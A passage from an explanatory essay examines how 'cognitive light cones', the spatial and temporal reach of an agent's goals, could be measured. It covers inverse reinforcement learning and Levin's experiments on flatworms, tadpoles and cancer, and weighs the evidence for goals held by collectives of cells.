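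Researchers can also try to infer from behaviour how many steps ahead a person plans. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model lets the depth of planning change from moment to moment, whereas the standard model assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Their model predicted 65 per cent of actions correctly in the crossing task, compared with 55 per cent for the standard model, and 72 per cent compared with 63 on the highway. Measures based on the inferred depth also correlated with how anxious or impulsive people said they were, so the model probably captures something real about them.

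These depths are still far below the height of a human cone. On the highway, Kim and colleagues had the model select from depths between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds, but a driver who looks four seconds ahead while overtaking may also be saving for retirement. The model also adds a learned estimate of what might happen beyond the planning depth, so even its shallowest planning reflects later events. An experiment with one task gives at most a lower limit on how far someone's goals reach, because the cone shows their *largest* goal and another task might reveal a larger one.

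### One behaviour, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the rewards it seems to be pursuing, much as economists infer preferences from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they share the basic problem that several different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity often remains even with an infinite amount of data. It may not matter to an engineer who only wants a robot to copy a good driver, since any reward that produces the right driving will do, but drawing the driver's cognitive light cone requires knowing the goal the driver actually has.

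This can badly distort a cone. For example, a dog may take one biscuit now over two in ten steps' time. It could be hungry and short-sighted, with *γ* = 0.9, so that the two later biscuits are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to it, less than one biscuit now. Or it could be far-sighted, with *γ* = 0.99, but nearly full, so that two biscuits are worth only 1.05 times as much as one. The later biscuits are then worth 1.05 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.95, and it still takes the single biscuit. The dog behaves the same way in both cases, although its horizon is ten times longer in the second.

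Changing the situation can distinguish them. If the wait is only six steps, the two biscuits are worth 1.06 to the hungry dog, which now waits, and 0.99 to the full dog, which still does not, even though it is the far-sighted one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result along these lines for agents that usually, but not always, choose the better option. Such an agent's rewards cannot be worked out from its behaviour in one environment, even if that behaviour is known perfectly, but they can be worked out from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments, apart from a constant that does not affect its choices. This supports the disturbance test, which repeatedly changes the environment.

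The same result holds if researchers observe agents with identical rewards and two different discount factors, provided they know the factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study the case where the factors are unknown. Their examples include doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds, perhaps because some give more weight to immediate changes in the patient. If a researcher assumes the wrong discount factors, a reward function may be false even if it is the only one that fits the behaviour. Yao and colleagues also found that with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors fitted the behaviour, so in many cases it should be possible to recover both the horizons and the goal. But they assumed that all the experts share one goal, which is reasonable for doctors on the same ward but not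 for agents as different as a doctor and a tick.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more than mathematical. When a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, one of the ingredients, or an end to its hunger. Adding another condition to the description gives another goal that fits what the mouse did. A second mouse makes the goal even harder to identify, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result always depends on the model the researcher chose.

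These possible goals differ in size, as the thermostat's room and sensor do, and experiments can rule some of them out. Two laboratories that test the same list of possible goals can agree on which ones remain, so the measurement can be repeatable even though the list is never complete. The outline they draw of the agent's cognitive light cone depends on that list, so they should report the two together.

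### Why wider and longer cones have no natural order

Suppose that researchers have solved these problems and measured two animals. One ranges widely, with goals that reach 1,000 metres away and one day ahead. The other hoards food, with goals that reach 10 metres away and 200 days ahead. Which has the larger cone depends on how one combines the two numbers:

| Way of combining distance and time | Ranger | Hoarder | Larger cone |
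|---|---|---|---|
| Distance × time, in metres and days | 1,000 | 2,000 | Hoarder |
| Distance² × time, in metres and days | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | Ranger |
| Distance + time, in metres and days | 1,001 | 210 | Ranger |
| Distance + time, in kilometres and days | 2 | 200.01 | Hoarder |

Adding the numbers makes the comparison depend on the units. Multiplying them avoids this, because a change of units alters both totals in the same proportion, but the result then depends on how many dimensions of space are counted. Levin draws all three as a single axis. The hoarder has the larger total if the distance along that axis is used as it is, and the ranger does if it is squared or cubed.

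Physicists can convert time into distance because the speed of light is the same for everyone. If biologists used that rate for animals, one day would equal 26 billion kilometres, and differences in distance would be negligible. Biologists have no comparable rate. They could choose how to weight time and distance for a particular purpose, such as working out which animal a new road would disturb more, but another purpose would justify other weights.

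Two agents can be ranked without weighting the axes if one's cone is larger on both, as a human's is compared with a bacterium's. Adding axes describes agents more fully but makes such clear cases rarer. If the axes varied independently, one of two randomly chosen agents would be ahead on both of two axes half the time, but on all of six axes only one time in 32. Pezzulo and Levin say that their dimensions are related, so clear cases are probably more common than this.

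### Efficiency instead of extent

Levin has since helped to develop a formula that does give a single number. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, treat intelligence as efficiency in searching for a solution, and define it as

*K* = log₁₀(cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the agent's search)

*K* measures how efficient an agent is compared with a blind search, which makes random moves under the same constraints. An agent that does no better than the blind search has *K* = 0, one that is ten times as efficient has *K* = 1, and each further point means another factor of ten.

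One of the two cases is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical trail to food ten cell lengths (100 micrometres) away. A cell moving at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so it would take 250 to 333 minutes (100² divided by this rate), or about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, to cover that distance. Real amoebae take about 100 seconds, which makes them 150 to 200 times as efficient and puts *K* between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for random movement would halve the time of the random search and lower *K* by 0.3, a small change on this scale.

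The other case is flatworms in water containing barium, which blocks potassium channels. Most worms lose their heads within three days. By day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate barium, with changed activity in about 2,700 genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the solution requires the right change in just ten of these genes, which leaves about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations to try. Even if 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. Comparing this with 37 days gives a *K* of about 21.

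Chis-Ciure and Levin regard the estimate as conservative, partly because the blind search covers only the 2,700 relevant genes, not all 138,026 sequences in their data. But it depends heavily on the assumption that ten genes must change in the right way. If three were enough, the same 100,000 cells could search all 3.3 billion combinations in about 112 years, and *K* would be 3 instead of 21, a difference of 18 orders of magnitude. They warn that *K* is only as good as its model of blind search, and argue that using the formula at least requires researchers to state their assumptions. That is a real advantage, but the value of 21 still depends on those assumptions and is not an established property of worms.

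*K* also doesn't measure how large a goal is, although it partly depends on distance. If the amoeba's food were ten times as far away, a random search would take 100 times as long, while a cell crawling at the same speed would take only ten times as long. *K* would then rise by 1 without the amoeba becoming any more skilful. But the worm's far higher score comes from the number of gene combinations, not from how far its goals extend in space or time.

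The horizon *H*, the number of steps that a system looks ahead, is the part of their framework closest to a cone. They estimate it as about 1 for the amoeba and 22,000 for the flatworm, and describe the difference as a great expansion in "predictive depth", though they call both figures educated guesses. The amoeba's figure comes from the third of a second that a chemical signal takes to diffuse across the cell. The worm's comes from the roughly six hours that its stem cells spend in one phase before dividing, counted in one-second steps. Both are durations of processes in the body and, like the 11 months of limb growth, are not evidence that the tissue anticipates anything.

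### Distances in other spaces

The worm searches among patterns of gene activity, and the distances between these can't be measured in metres. But distance need not be physical. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Fields and Levin (2022) define a space as any collection of states with some way to say how far apart they are. For DNA, one can count the letters that differ, so GATTACA and GACTATA are two units apart. On this view, intelligence is skill in moving through a space towards preferred states, including getting out of dead ends.

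This provides a way to measure the cone in each space, but no way to convert between spaces. The measures also depend on the observer. Fields and Levin argue that no experiment can establish which spaces a system itself uses, because everything an experimenter learns must cross the boundary between the system and its surroundings. It is like trying to work out how a program stores its data from its inputs and outputs alone. Researchers can build a model that predicts the system well, but several such models may be equally useful. If so, a bacterium may have one cone in micrometres and another in patterns of gene activity, with no fact about which is right. Fields and Levin leave a formal "IQ" for a space to future work, and it would measure skill rather than the size of a goal.

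Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, measure distance in a different way, by including the thinking needed to reach a goal. Suppose a visitor to a city can walk 1 kilometre with eight turnings or 1.4 kilometres with one. If each turning is as burdensome as 100 metres of walking, the routes count as 1.8 and 1.5 kilometres, so the longer one is effectively shorter. Archer and colleagues calculate such distances for simulated agents, for example in a five-by-five grid with the goal in the middle. By steps alone, each corner is four moves from the goal. Adding the information that the agent has to process on the way changes the distances and distorts the grid. Distances can also differ by direction, just as walking uphill takes more effort than walking back down.

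This is a convincing way to measure how far a goal is *for a particular agent*, and it could improve the horizontal axis of a disturbance test. But the researcher has to decide how to weigh information against movement and has to know the goal beforehand. A boundary around every goal the agent can reach within a fixed total of the two would show how far it can act, which Levin's 2022 definition excludes.

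### The causal footprint

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) proposes a measure based on the light cone from physics, the region of space and time that signals from an agent could reach. The measure adds up the dissipation in that region, meaning the energy and structure irreversibly used up, and subtracts the dissipation that would have occurred there if the agent had been a passive object. If the total is 1,000 units when the agent acts and would have been 900 with a passive object in its place, the agent's causal footprint is 100. The subtraction excludes dissipation that the agent did not cause, such as that from an avalanche it only watched.

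An agent's footprint includes an avalanche it starts by accident, so a hiker who dislodges a stone can have a larger footprint than someone who spends an afternoon drafting a plan for the next century. Fagan therefore adds a mathematical operation that keeps only the part of the footprint relevant to a goal, and defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work per unit of information irreversibly processed. But the researcher has to supply the goal. The method could show how efficiently an agent pursues that goal, but it cannot identify the goal or determine how far it extends. The physical light cone cannot be used to measure the goal's extent either, because it does not vary with the agent's goals.

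### What an accepted measure would have to do

A measure of cognitive light cones could first be tested on simulated agents whose goals are known. One team could program agents with goals of different sizes, and another could try to estimate the size of each agent's cone without seeing the code. The estimate would have to stay the same if an agent gained a longer-range sensor but kept the same goals, and shrink if its programmers removed a distant goal. To avoid attributing goals to everything, the measure would also have to find no cone for a ball rolling into a pit.

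Nobody can look up the right answer for animals and cells, so researchers would have to test the outline by its predictions. They could map half of the distances and delays, forecast how the agent will respond at the rest, and compare the result with a forecast based only on known mechanisms, as sceptics about goals in cells would ask. They would need to report which possible goals they tested, how much effort each correction took and the length of a time step, and to publish the whole outline before anyone reduces it to one number.

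Existing tests of planning in animals, and of the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, could supply some of the points. For each one, researchers would have to show that the agent was working towards the distant state, rather than solving one nearby problem after another until it got there. If an agent is working towards a distant state, changing only that state should change what the agent does now.

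## Whether joined cells pursue larger goals than single cells

Researchers can watch a cone change size by connecting and disconnecting cells and seeing what they build. A single cell keeps its own chemistry in order, while a salamander's cells can together regrow a leg. Levin thinks gap junctions account for much of this difference by joining many small feedback loops into a large one. In his account of cancer, some cells leave the large loop and go back to pursuing goals on the scale of a single cell.

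### From a cell's set point to a tissue's

A cell that regulates its own acidity measures it, compares it with a set point and pumps ions in or out to close the gap. Levin argues that gap junctions enlarge each of these steps:

1. The cells measure a larger region. A cell deep inside a tissue can respond, through its neighbours, to something that happens at the edge.
2. They store a larger pattern. Ion channels and gap junctions themselves open and close in response to voltage, so a brief change in voltage can become a lasting one. A lone cell can hold one voltage steady, but a network can hold a pattern of different voltages across a whole tissue and restore it after a disturbance.
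3. They make larger changes. Cells that grow, move and divide together can reshape an organ.

Gap junctions also obscure where a signal came from. Doctor and colleagues give the example of calcium spreading from an injured cell. A hormone, by contrast, reaches receptors on a cell's surface, so the cell can respond to it as something from outside. Levin calls the calcium signal a false memory for the cell that receives it but a true memory for the group, because the injury happened to one of its members.

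Suppose an injured cell has a stress level of 10, its four neighbours have none, and a cell starts repairs when its level is above 1. While the cells are separate, only the injured one starts repairs. If they share the stress evenly, each has a level of 2, so all five start repairs. The neighbours are then relieving stress that began in the injured cell, although each is lowering only its own.

But each cell still has its original set point of no internal stress. Sharing has recruited four helpers, but neither the individual cells nor the group has gained a target as large as a leg. For that, the tissue must also store a pattern for the whole leg, as the second step requires. So an experiment that shows cells helping one another is evidence of coordination, but it is evidence of a larger goal only if it also shows what the cells are working towards.

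### Equally selfish cells

Levin writes that the cells in a body are "equally selfish" when compared with bacteria or cancer cells, but that they work for a larger self. He adds that a cell cannot profit by cheating a neighbour it is joined to, because the harm comes back to it.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how this could work. Two cells can each share a nutrient or hoard it. If both share, each gets 3 units, and if both hoard, each gets 1. If only one hoards, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A separate cell therefore does better by hoarding, whatever the other does. But if everything the cells obtain spreads evenly between them, a lone hoarder ends up with 2.5 units, less than the 3 it would get by sharing. Sharing is also better when the other cell hoards, because it brings 2.5 units instead of 1, so sharing is now in each cell's own interest.

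This depends on how much passes between the cells. If only half of what they obtain spreads evenly, a lone hoarder gets 3.75 units and again gains by hoarding. Real gap junctions let through only ions and small molecules, and cells can close them.

Evolutionary biologists also have an older explanation for why cells cooperate. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a skin cell that dies on schedule helps copies of its genes survive in eggs or sperm. This explains why natural selection favours cooperation, and gap junctions might explain how cells achieve it. But gap junctions cannot be the whole mechanism, because red blood cells travel singly and still serve the body. Levin accepts that other kinds of signal can bind a self together. That makes his view more plausible but harder to test, because the boundary of the self no longer has to match any particular set of connections.

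### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, published in 2017 by Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, describes an experiment from Levin's laboratory on the species *Dugesia japonica*. The researchers cut off the worms' heads and tails and kept the middle pieces for three days in water containing octanol, which blocks gap junctions. After three weeks in total, a quarter of the pieces had grown a head at each end.

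Most of the other worms looked normal, and the researchers at first assumed that the treatment had not affected them, according to Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017). When they cut these worms again in plain water, about a quarter of them also grew two heads.

| Worms before cutting | Treatment after cutting | Number | Result |
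|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Octanol | 593 | 25% grew two heads |
| Two-headed, from octanol | Plain water | 100 | All grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, from octanol | Plain water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, from octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Two-headed, from octanol | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% grew one head |
| Normal-looking, from octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% grew two heads |

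Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, so leftover drug cannot explain what happened weeks later. Durant and colleagues found no difference between ordinary worms and treated worms that looked normal in the head and tail genes they tested or in the distribution of stem cells, but they did find a difference in voltage. In treated worms that later grew two heads, the cells near the tail had been depolarised (the voltage across their membranes was unusually small). Depolarisation is normal in a planarian's head but not in its tail.

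The drug SCH-28080, which blocks an ion pump, has the opposite effect and makes that voltage larger, or hyperpolarises the cells. The worms it returned to one head kept growing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. This is good evidence that voltage helps cause the change. But the voltage dye reached only about a twentieth of a millimetre into the worm, so the pattern in deeper tissue is unknown. The measurements also concentrated on worms that later grew two heads. Comparing them with treated worms that later grew one would show whether voltage predicts how many heads an individual worm will grow.

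Other work supports the basic effect. The review *Innexins* reports that reducing the activity of any one of three gap-junction genes also produces two-headed worms. In the preprint *Two-headed planaria*, a lone researcher describes replicating the two-headed form with gap-junction blockers. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism for Ion Channel and Stem Cell Research* recounts that Marsh and Beams had already controlled the head-to-tail axis electrically in the 1940s and 1950s. The result from recutting normal-looking worms is more surprising, and it would be the most useful one for other laboratories to repeat.

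A second head does not by itself show that someone has rewritten a memory. After Levin's laboratory sent 15 worm fragments into space and one came back with two heads, Sluys and Stocchino (2017) objected in *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* that two-headed planarians also arise spontaneously and under many experimental conditions. The laboratory replied in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration that cannot be explained by a null hypothesis* that many of Sluys and Stocchino's examples came from other species. It based its own estimate of how rare the form is on many thousands of *D. japonica* observed over 17 years. The dispute matters little for the octanol experiment, in which a quarter of nearly 600 worms grew two heads, far too many to be an accident.

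Two-headed flatworms do not always produce two-headed descendants. In *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity in microscopic flatworms*, researchers cut up six two-headed worms and followed the surviving pieces as they reproduced by dividing. None of their offspring had two heads. The parent's shape alone therefore does not explain the lasting change in *D. japonica*.

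### A stored worm or a switch at the wound

Levin describes the normal-looking treated worms as holding a false memory that a correct worm has two heads, but it would then be odd that three-quarters of them regrow only one. A model from Durant and colleagues fits the numbers better. In this model, an ordinary worm has a body-wide memory that keeps suppressing chance variation, and octanol breaks it. Each later cut then carries the same chance of producing a two-headed worm. If a quarter of the remaining normal-looking worms regrow two heads at each cut, about 42 per cent (0.75³) will still have one head after three cuts. On this account, the normal-looking worms have lost a set point without acquiring a new one.

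The two-headed worms are better evidence for a changed set point. All 100 grew two heads again in plain water and stopped growing when the new body was complete. The researchers altered something in the system, and it then worked towards a different goal, as happens in fever.

Most planarian biologists explain the choice between head and tail by chemical signals, especially a family of proteins called Wnt. *Planarian microtubules form a network within muscle and regulate injury-induced genes essential for regeneration patterning* describes the sequence in a related species. Injury switches on the gene *wnt1* at every wound and *notum*, which inhibits Wnt, mainly at wounds that face forwards. Where Wnt stays active, it works through the gene *beta-catenin-1* to suppress a head and promote a tail. *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* reports that if researchers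 block that gene, worms grow heads in place of tails, and even uninjured worms sprout heads around their edges.

Blocking the chemical signal *activin-2* also makes worms grow backward-facing heads, as Cloutier, McMann and colleagues found in *activin-2 is required for regeneration of polarity on the planarian anterior-posterior axis* (2021). Inhibiting Wnt restores head regrowth in some flatworm species that normally lack it, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of whole-body regeneration across planarian flatworms*. Biologists have not settled the core mechanism that determines whether a head or a tail grows, so the chemical account is incomplete too.

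A model from Levin's own laboratory, described in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019), simulates chemical gradients that form on their own as the worm's tissue transports signalling molecules in a particular direction. The model predicts what share of fragments will grow two heads, and it correctly predicted the results of cuts that the researchers had not yet tried. Such a gradient can re-form in a fragment and guide regrowth without anything comparing the fragment with a stored plan of a worm.

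Durant and colleagues object that existing molecular models cannot explain why two-headedness lasts through repeated cutting. But a lasting change does not have to be electrical, because chemical networks can also have two stable states, as the bacterial *lac* operon does. Voltage and Wnt may well be part of the same causal chain, since Durant and colleagues expect voltage to act on the genes that build a head.

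The size of the cone depends less on whether the memory is electrical or chemical than on what it contains. The simple rule "grow a head at any wound where the tissue is depolarised" accounts for most of the table, as long as the tissue near each wound keeps its voltage. It also fits two results in *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a review of drug experiments on ordinary worms. A drug that depolarises the worms can give them two heads, and SCH-28080 can leave them with no head. The rule concerns one wound, perhaps a millimetre or two across, while a stored plan of the whole worm would span its full length, which was 5 to 20 millimetres in these experiments. The octanol experiment shows that joined cells keep a lasting record that affects what they build, but it doesn't establish which of the two they record.

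*Looking for keys in model organisms* (Rorot, 2026) examines how researchers turned the flatworm into a model of cognition. Rorot argues that the view of its cells as agents that process information rests partly on experiments and partly on stipulation. A known risk of assigning a function to one structure is overlooking other parts that are always present and may contribute. Someone who credits voltage with storing the body plan could easily miss a contribution from muscle, nerves or Wnt.

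### Faces that rearrange themselves

A tadpole's eyes, nostrils and jaws normally move as it becomes a frog. Levin's laboratory made tadpoles in which these organs started in the wrong places, and nicknamed them "Picasso tadpoles". Levin reports that the organs took unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped in roughly the right places. Most of the animals became largely normal frogs. If each organ had simply moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frogs' faces would have been as scrambled as the tadpoles'. Kelly McLaughlin's laboratory, also at Tufts, described similar corrections in 2019.

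A feedback loop with some delay would overshoot and return, so the experiment is good evidence of error correction. It is weaker evidence that the goal is a whole face, because a normal face would also result if each organ only moved until it was the right distance from its nearest neighbours.

Another of Levin's experiments suggests a limit to what the body corrects. His laboratory made tadpoles with an eye on the tail, and the animals could see with it. When the tail died back during metamorphosis, the eye survived and ended up on the frog's rear. Levin reasonably presents this as a sign of how competent the eye's cells are. But the body also left a large departure from normal frog anatomy uncorrected. If the cells have a goal for the arrangement of the face, it apparently does not extend to removing eyes from elsewhere.

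Newt kidney tubules are a clearer case of cells reaching the same result by different means. The wall of a tubule is normally eight to ten cells around. When researchers made the cells abnormally large, fewer of them formed a tube with an opening of the usual width. With the very largest cells, a single cell bent around itself to form the tube. The width therefore doesn't depend on a fixed number of cells, so something must regulate the width itself. Reaching that width is a goal on a scale larger than a normal cell, though far smaller than a newt.

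Transplants suggest that joined cells can pursue goals on a still larger scale. When surgeons graft a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turns into something like a leg, which would suit that position. A transplanted limb can also change how many fingers it grows to match its new place on the body. The cells at the tip of the graft respond to where the graft is attached, many cell widths away. Chemical signals spreading from the flank could cause this, so the transplants show that position affects distant cells, but not how the tissue represents that position.

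### A simulation of goals that grow

Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, tested in a computer simulation whether evolution could turn small goals into large ones. The tissue was a flat grid of cells that all began blue and had to form a French flag, an old puzzle in biology about how identical cells can form three regions in the right order. A cell's colour depended on how much of one signalling molecule it held: red for up to 5 units, white for 5 to 10 and blue for more than 10.

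Each cell started with 70 units of energy, lost 0.8 at every step and died if it ran out, which would take about 88 steps without any reward. It gained more energy the more closely its stripe matched the flag. A small neural network, identical in every cell of a tissue, controlled the gap junctions and set how much of the signalling molecule the cell passed on. It could also make the cell send a "stress" molecule or one that reduced stress. Evolution ran for 250 generations of 350 tissues, and the tissues that looked most like the flag after 100 steps left the most offspring.

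An all-blue tissue scores about 33 per cent, because a third of the flag is blue. The evolved tissue averaged 94.4 per cent over 20 runs. At step 110, beyond the period the tissue had evolved to handle, Pio-Lopez and colleagues turned two columns of the red stripe white. The tissue repaired the red stripe within ten steps, though a few blue cells appeared in the white stripe. When they turned the entire red stripe white, the tissue could not recover and died. The smaller repair is still significant because the tissue had not been selected for it.

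The tissue does steer towards a pattern far larger than a cell, but the programmers supplied much of that larger goal. Each cell received as input the size of its group and how far that was from the size of a complete stripe. The cell's energy reward also depended on the whole stripe. The reward is a reasonable simplification, since in nature a cell often dies if its body fails. The input is harder to justify, because how real cells could measure the group's error is what needs to be explained. Running the simulation again without that input would show how much of the result depends on it.

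Stress sharing also mattered less than the theory suggests. Of ten successful tissues that Pio-Lopez and colleagues evolved, only the one they focused on needed stress as a signal. When they forced its stress to zero, its average score fell to 67.3 per cent, but three of the other tissues scored better without the signal. When they changed the target halfway through development, the stress-using tissue averaged 89.2 per cent and the other nine averaged 73. A single tissue could have done better for many reasons, so this only hints that stress helps cells adapt. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, which reports a related simulation, also leaves the test in living tissue to future work.

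The simulated tissue sometimes stayed still for a long time and then suddenly rearranged itself, so Pio-Lopez and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real flatworms. They used a drug to make worms that regrew without heads, and followed 181 of them until they died. Biologists had assumed that such worms had finished regenerating. After at least four weeks without any change in shape, 22 per cent began to remodel, and most of those grew a normal head. The other 78 per cent, unable to eat without heads, shrank until they died without changing shape. If the missing head counts as an error that the tissue can correct, the feedback loop is weak, because such a large error lasted for weeks in every worm and was never corrected in most. The simulation had predicted that sudden changes might happen, but not when or in how many worms.

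### Cancer as a shrinking self

Levin explains cancer as the same mechanism in reverse. Carcinogens and oncogenes (cancer-causing genes) can close gap junctions. When a cell no longer shares signals with its neighbours, the boundary of its self shrinks from the whole body to its own surface, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. It divides as much as it can and moves to wherever conditions are best, much as its single-celled ancestors did. Intermediate stages are possible, such as teratomas, which are tumours that contain teeth, hair or skin but do not form a body.

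Levin thinks cancer also shrinks the cone in time. Healthy cells maintain a body for up to a century, whereas cancer cells may kill their host, and therefore themselves, within a year. But as with limb regrowth, how long a process lasts doesn't show how far into the future the cells' goals extend.

The theory predicts that disrupting signals between cells should cause cancerous behaviour without any mutation, and that restoring them should prevent tumours even when an oncogene is present. Levin's laboratory reports both effects in tadpoles.

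In one set of experiments, the researchers depolarised a particular population of cells in genetically normal tadpoles. The tadpoles' pigment cells then multiplied and spread into other tissues, as melanoma cells do. This shows that cells can behave this way without a mutation, but it fits less well with the idea that they do so because they are isolated. The pigment cells were responding to a signal from the depolarised cells. Levin also notes that, although only some tadpoles converted, all the pigment cells within one animal converted together. If each cell had become a separate self, the cells would be more likely to differ, so they seem to have responded as a group to a faulty signal.

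In the other experiments, the researchers gave tadpole embryos human oncogenes, including mutant forms of *KRAS* and *p53*, which normally led to tumours. When they also added an ion channel that hyperpolarised the cells, fewer tumours formed. In one example Levin shows, the tissue developed normally despite containing a large amount of the oncogene's product. Hyperpolarising cells with light-controlled channels also worked.

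The added channel was in the same cells as the oncogene, so it could have changed those cells directly, without reconnecting them to other cells. Levin's group traced part of the effect to a transporter that brings butyrate, a small fatty acid, into the cell, where it alters which genes are active. In this mechanism, voltage changes the cell's chemistry, which changes its gene activity, all within a single cell, so this part of the effect can be explained without assuming that the cells form a larger self.

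### Evidence from mammals

Some experiments in mammals support the idea that healthy surroundings can restrain cancer cells. In the 1970s Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee put cells from a mouse teratocarcinoma, a tumour that resembles embryonic tissue, into early mouse embryos. The embryos developed into healthy mice, with some of their tissue descended from the tumour cells. But these tumour cells had nearly normal chromosomes, so the result may not apply to tumours whose chromosomes are heavily damaged.

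After its work on tadpoles, Levin's group turned to human cells and reported in 2022 that some drugs acting on ion channels slowed the growth of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, in a dish. Because the dish contained no organ for the cells to rejoin, the experiment can show that voltage affects growth, but not that the cells returned to a larger goal.

Brain tumours in mice are a serious difficulty for the simple version of the theory, because connections to other cells make these cancer cells more dangerous. In 2015 a team in Heidelberg led by Frank Winkler found that human glioma cells growing in mouse brains joined up through long, thin tubes with gap junctions. The joined cells survived radiotherapy better than isolated ones. Other cancer cells that spread to the brain form gap junctions with the healthy cells there, which helps the cancer cells grow.

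Levin could answer that a tumour of this kind is a self, larger than a cell and at odds with the body. He mentions that some biologists already regard tumours as organs. This extension of his theory is reasonable, but the theory would then no longer predict that opening gap junctions should suppress cancer. If both isolated and connected cells can count as selves smaller than the body, the theory needs a way to predict which connections make cells serve the body.

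### Mutation and tissue organisation

The standard explanation of cancer is that a cell acquires mutations in genes that control growth and survival, and its descendants multiply faster than their neighbours. Human tumours usually carry such mutations. The drug imatinib, which blocks the protein produced by one of them, controls chronic myeloid leukaemia in most patients. It acts inside the cell and does not reconnect it to a tissue. Levin's account is compatible with this if mutations are one way to disconnect a cell, and he thinks oncogenes close gap junctions. But then the two theories agree about many cancers, and distinguishing them requires cases without a mutation, or with a mutation but no tumour, such as the tadpoles.

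Soto and Sonnenschein explain cancer as a disorder of tissue organisation. They hold that cells multiply and move by default, and that a tumour forms when the surrounding tissue stops restraining them. In 2004 they and their colleagues exposed either the supporting tissue of rats' mammary glands or the milk-duct cells to a carcinogen, then recombined the two. Tumours appeared when the supporting tissue had been exposed, even if the duct cells had not, but none appeared when only the duct cells had been exposed.

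This theory explains the tadpoles and Mintz's mice about as well as Levin's does, because both theories say that a cell's neighbours can cause or prevent cancer. They differ over whether cancer cells have abandoned a goal that healthy tissue has, or have only lost a restraint, like a parked car that rolls downhill when its handbrake fails. Both theories predict that a tumour can stop growing, so preferring Levin's would require evidence that healthy cells work towards a particular structure and that recovered cancer cells resume work on it.

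### Telling a larger goal from better coordination

Everyone in these disputes accepts that joined cells influence one another over long distances. Levin also claims that they correct errors in a structure larger than any of them. A good test would create a structure in which every part has normal neighbours but the whole is wrong. In the simulated flag, the stripes could run blue, white, red, white, blue. Every border also occurs in the correct flag, so cells that follow only rules about their neighbours should leave the pattern unchanged. A tissue that has the three-striped flag as its goal should remove the extra stripes. Researchers would have to remove the input that specifies the size of each cell's stripe, because it would make the test too easy.

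In living tissue, the equivalent would be to move a tadpole's eye together with a wide patch of its surroundings, so that only distant parts of the face are in the wrong place. Other experiments could separate voltage from connection, or a stored plan from a simple switch:

| Experiment | Expected if joined cells share a larger goal | Expected if local rules are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Move an eye and its surroundings together | The whole patch travels back towards its normal place | The eye stays where it is within the patch, and only the patch's edges change |
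| Give a worm a voltage pattern for a new body shape that no known drug or gene change produces | The worm builds that shape, stops, and rebuilds it after another cut | The worm grows a familiar shape or a malformed one |
| Reopen a tumour's gap junctions to healthy tissue while keeping its voltage abnormal | The tumour cells start building the normal organ | The tumour keeps growing, or stops without building anything |
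| Correct a tumour's voltage while keeping its gap junctions closed | Little improvement | Improvement, if voltage acts within each cell |

No single row would be decisive. For example, healthy tissue could guide a tumour by signals that don't pass through gap junctions, and a long-range chemical gradient could carry an eye back to its place. If the cells also restored that gradient after a disturbance, it would be serving as the set point, and would be largely indistinguishable from a stored goal. Researchers could then measure the goal by finding the largest disturbance that the cells correct. In the newt's kidney, that is at least the width of a tubule. In the flatworm, it may be a single wound or the whole body, and the two-headed worms are consistent with either.

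## How far the goals of animals and groups reach

Animals are easier to test than tissues, because an experimenter can offer them a choice today whose benefit comes only tomorrow. Researchers have done this with jays, apes and ravens, and the results are the best available check on the outlines in Levin's diagram. Groups are harder to test, because researchers first have to show that a colony or a company has goals of its own.

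### The limits drawn for a dog

Levin and his co-authors have put the edge of an animal's concern in several places:

| Source | Animal | What it supposedly cannot care about |
|---|---|---|
| Levin, 2019, caption | Dog | Events several miles away, or two weeks ahead |
| Levin, 2019, main text | Dog | Events next month, or in the adjacent town |
| Levin, 2022 | Rat | Events two months ahead in an adjacent town |
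| Doctor and colleagues, 2022 | Dog | Events 100 miles away and two months ahead |

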